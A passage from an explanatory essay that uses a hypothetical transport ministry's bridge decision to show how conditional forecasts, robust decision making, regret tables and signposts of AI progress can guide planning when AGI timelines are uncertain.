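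The 48 per cent is also the probability of AGI, not of a singularity. Suppose the ministry thinks that a singularity would not come without AGI, and that AGI by 2056 would have a 50 per cent chance of bringing one by then. Then q is 24 per cent, and coverage lies between 68 and 92 per cent. But AGI might empty the bridge without a singularity, by replacing the office workers who now drive across it. In that case the ministry should exclude AGI instead, and publish a probability of 48 per cent.

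### How conditional forecasts go wrong

The condition often disappears when people quote the forecast. A heading in the institute's own article gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition. An editor can catch this by reading each quoted figure alone and asking whether a stranger could name the condition. The ministry should put the condition in the same sentence as the number and in the title of every chart, because people copy charts without the text around them.

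A harder error to notice occurs when the condition is correlated with the quantity being forecast. If there is no singularity by 2056, AI is more likely to have progressed slowly, which may also mean lower incomes and less traffic. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, there is a 50 per cent chance of a singularity, and traffic grows by 40 per cent if there isn't one. With slow progress, the chance is 10 per cent, and traffic grows by 10 per cent if there isn't one. A forecaster who averages the two growth figures gets 25 per cent. But the no-singularity cases include 50 per cent of the fast worlds and 90 per cent of the slow ones, so the correct conditional forecast is (0.5 × 40 + 0.9 × 10) / 1.4, or about 21 per cent. One way to find this error is to ask forecasters what they would change if they learned for certain that no singularity would happen by 2056.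 If they would change nothing, they may have ignored the possibility of a singularity instead of conditioning on its absence.

Readers also mistake scenarios for predictions, much as by 1962 they had mistaken a population projection for a forecast. Peter Denning points out in Communications of the ACM that professional futurists don't offer scenarios as forecasts, though they sometimes attach probabilities to them. Readers can easily lose track of the distinction when the same people write both. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls *AI 2027* a "descriptive forecast" and announces a "prescriptive" scenario about how the American government should act. A reader who took the new scenario for a prediction would think the group expects what it is recommending. A long chain of events with no overall probability is a warning sign, because ten steps that each have an 80 per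 cent chance of following from the last have only an 11 per cent chance of all happening.

Some forecasts become outdated because nobody moves the end date. If the ministry is still using "traffic to 2056" in 2046, it is looking only ten years ahead when it approves repairs that should last for forty. The probability needs updating too. At a constant 2 per cent a year, ten years without a singularity reduce the chance of one by 2056 from 45 to 33 per cent. Informed opinion can also move in either direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median for machines that outperform people at every task came 13 years earlier than in a survey held a year before, while Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. An auditor can check for this problem by comparing successive editions of the outlook. If the end date and the probability are the same in both, probably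 nobody has reviewed them.

### Plans that don't need a prediction

The ministry still has to decide what to build, even though its conditional forecast gives no traffic figures for outcomes with about a quarter of the probability. Robust decision making, the method in Lempert and colleagues' book, is meant for such cases. They call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely its possible futures are or how to value the results. They ask which actions today would do reasonably well in many different futures, rather than what the future will bring.

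1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties outside the planners' control, the ways in which both might affect the results, and the measures of success.
2. Use a computer to combine these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios.
3. Choose a promising strategy and search for scenarios in which it does badly.
4. Use those failures to design a better strategy, then search again.
5. Describe the futures in which the final strategy still fails, so that decision-makers know what they are betting against.

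Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One strategy enforced ten-year pollution targets whatever they cost, and it failed in futures where cutting pollution in poor countries was several times as expensive as in the past. They then tried a "safety valve", which relaxed the targets whenever the cost passed 1 per cent of national income. This strategy did much better, but in its worst future unchecked pollution caused waves of epidemics. No strategy in the model did well there, which suggested looking for actions outside the model, such as public health programmes. The study demonstrates the method but is not a guide to policy, because its simulation was very simple and RAND staff stood in for the people a real policy would affect.

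Scenarios are also useful on a smaller scale. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Participants could discover where their institutions lacked the means to respond without believing that such a release was likely. AI Futures Project tests proposals by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. In its view, many proposals for handling AGI fail this test. The ministry could do the same for its bridge by writing out, year by year, who would pay the builders if toll income stopped in 2040.

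*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI policy and proposes a public registry of responses to possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Some organisations might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The proposal is untested, but a transport ministry could file such a plan without knowing when a crisis would come.

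### A regret table for the bridge

A small version of robust decision making needs only pen and paper. It compares strategies by their regret, an idea that Lempert and colleagues take from the statistician L. J. Savage:

regret = best result available in that future − result of the chosen strategy

The table gives invented net benefits in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Strategy | No singularity, traffic grows | No singularity, traffic stays flat | Singularity empties the bridge | Singularity doubles traffic | Largest regret |
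|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wide bridge now | 200 (0) | 20 (40) | −250 (230) | 500 (0) | 230 |
| Build a narrow bridge with room for widening | 150 (50) | 60 (0) | −170 (150) | 420 (80) | 150 |
| Repair the old bridge | 0 (200) | 40 (20) | −20 (0) | 50 (450) | 450 |

If a singularity leaves the bridge unused, repairing the old one is the best choice, with a loss of £20 million. The wide bridge loses £250 million, so its regret is £230 million. A ministry that looked only at the worst possible loss would choose repairs, but it would give up £450 million if traffic doubled. The narrow bridge isn't the best choice if a singularity happens, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

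The narrow bridge does worst, compared with the alternatives, if a singularity leaves it empty, so the ministry should next look for a strategy that loses less in that future. It could, for example, repair the old bridge for ten years, buy the land for a new one and then decide whether to build it.

| Strategy | No singularity, traffic grows | No singularity, traffic stays flat | Singularity empties the bridge | Singularity doubles traffic | Largest regret |
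|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair for ten years, then decide | 110 (90) | 45 (15) | −35 (15) | 390 (110) | 110 |

Waiting is never the best strategy in hindsight, but it is at most £110 million worse than the best. To fill in the tables, the ministry had to accept that a singularity could greatly reduce or increase traffic, but it didn't have to predict which.

### Keeping the decision open

If traffic grows as usual, the ministry loses £90 million by waiting instead of building the wide bridge at once. In return, it gets ten more years of evidence, which is useful only if the ministry acts on it. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be flexible to avoid a hard choice or leave it to a successor. The ministry can guard against this by publishing a rule now, for example that it will build the wide bridge if more than 30,000 vehicles a day are using the old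 one in 2036 and no signpost has appeared.

Some writers recommend the same approach for countries. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI development takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments have the resources to act early and rules that respond quickly to changing conditions. Staying flexible is harder in some cases than in others. A government can often revise a rule within a year, but it can't easily move the foundations of a bridge once they have been poured.

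At a meeting that FAS (2026) describes, policymakers and experts looked for "no-regrets" actions that the American government could take to prepare for risks from AI. Taken literally, a no-regrets action has zero regret in every future, and no strategy for the bridge meets that standard. Cheap preparations may come close. For example, if the ministry could resell the land for what it paid, buying it early would cost only the interest.

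### Paying for early warning

A signpost is useful only if someone can observe it in time and the ministry knows how to respond. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI. Planners who assume AGI is far off should revise that assumption if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both would be hard to observe. A project of several weeks takes a person 80 hours or more, far longer than the tasks METR can measure reliably. The AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but Sarma and colleagues expect competition and fear of regulation to make them reluctant to publish the results. The ministry should therefore add signposts it can observe itself, such as the share of local office workers who still commute or the number of driverless lorries on its roads.

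Planners should also check their signposts often. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A planner who had chosen three hours as a signpost and checked it every January would have learned eight months late that AI had passed it.

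The institute's panel also provides signposts that could raise or lower the ministry's estimate. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster's date was 2028. The ministry might raise its probability of a singularity if AI reached this level before 2028 and lower it if AI hadn't done so by 2032. It could also follow the panel's answers to questions about AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the institute designed these questions to find out whether forecasters expect AI's improvements to AI to cause an explosion of capabilities.

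How much the ministry should spend on monitoring depends on how many mistakes monitoring would prevent. Suppose there is a 12 per cent chance that a singularity empties the bridge and an 88 per cent chance that traffic grows as usual. If a singularity is coming, monitoring has a one-in-four chance of giving warning before construction starts. The ministry would then switch from the wide bridge to repairs and save £230 million. Monitoring is therefore worth 0.12 × 0.25 × £230 million, or £6.9 million.

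False alarms can cancel this gain. If monitoring also gave a warning in 5 per cent of cases without a singularity, and the ministry abandoned a bridge worth £200 million each time, the expected loss would be 0.88 × 0.05 × 200, or £8.8 million. The ministry would then do better not to monitor at all. But if it responded to a signpost only by pausing for further checks, at a cost of £10 million, false alarms would cost about £0.4 million on average. The first response to a signpost should therefore usually be cheap and reversible.

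Mengesha adds that false alarms reduce people's trust in a warning system, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding and skilled staff, monitoring tends to become occasional reviews that come too late. The ministry should therefore include the cost of several decades of monitoring in its comparison.

### Whether the probabilities come back

Critics can object that robust decision making only hides the probabilities in the choice of scenarios. The regret table gives every column the same weight, however unlikely that future is. Suppose someone adds a future in which machines move so much freight that the wide bridge is worth £2,000 million, the narrow one £1,700 million and waiting £1,600 million. The largest regret rises to £400 million for waiting and £300 million for the narrow bridge, so the wide bridge now looks best. The result would be the same even if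 this future had one chance in a million. If the ministry leaves the column out, it treats that future as impossible, so it makes a judgment about probability either way.

Lempert and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their method is most vulnerable when the set of scenarios is too narrow, and they advise planners to include doubtful futures at first and remove them later if they don't survive scrutiny. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, likewise recommends that governments prepare for a full range of AI futures, including superintelligence within five years. But a wide set can mislead too. As Savage recognised, choosing the strategy with the smallest possible regret can give a very unlikely disaster too much influence, so someone still has to judge which futures to include in the table.

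Defenders of the method can reply that it leaves the judgment until late and makes it much smaller. Planners find a good strategy, identify the futures in which it fails and ask how likely those would have to be before another strategy did better, without first agreeing on a probability for every future. In the pollution study, the safety valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 scenarios. Lempert and colleagues calculated that decision-makers should keep it unless they thought each of those 51 nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would raise the combined probability of the 51 from about 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. When they allowed for unforeseen technological advances, the ratio fell to five.

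The reply still relies on some probabilities. Lempert and colleagues chose their scenarios by spreading values evenly over the range of each uncertainty, so "ten times as likely" means ten times as likely as under that even spread. Different ranges would have produced a different number of failures and perhaps a different ratio.

The same calculation shows how much agreement the ministry needs on the bridge. Suppose again that traffic either grows or disappears after a singularity. Compared with waiting ten years, building the wide bridge now gains £90 million if traffic grows and loses £215 million if the bridge is empty. Building does better on average as long as the chance of an empty bridge is below 90/(90 + 215), or about 30 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent can both vote to build, even though waiting has the smaller maximum regret.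 A colleague who puts it at 40 per cent should vote to wait, and the ministry would then have to examine the reasons for that figure.
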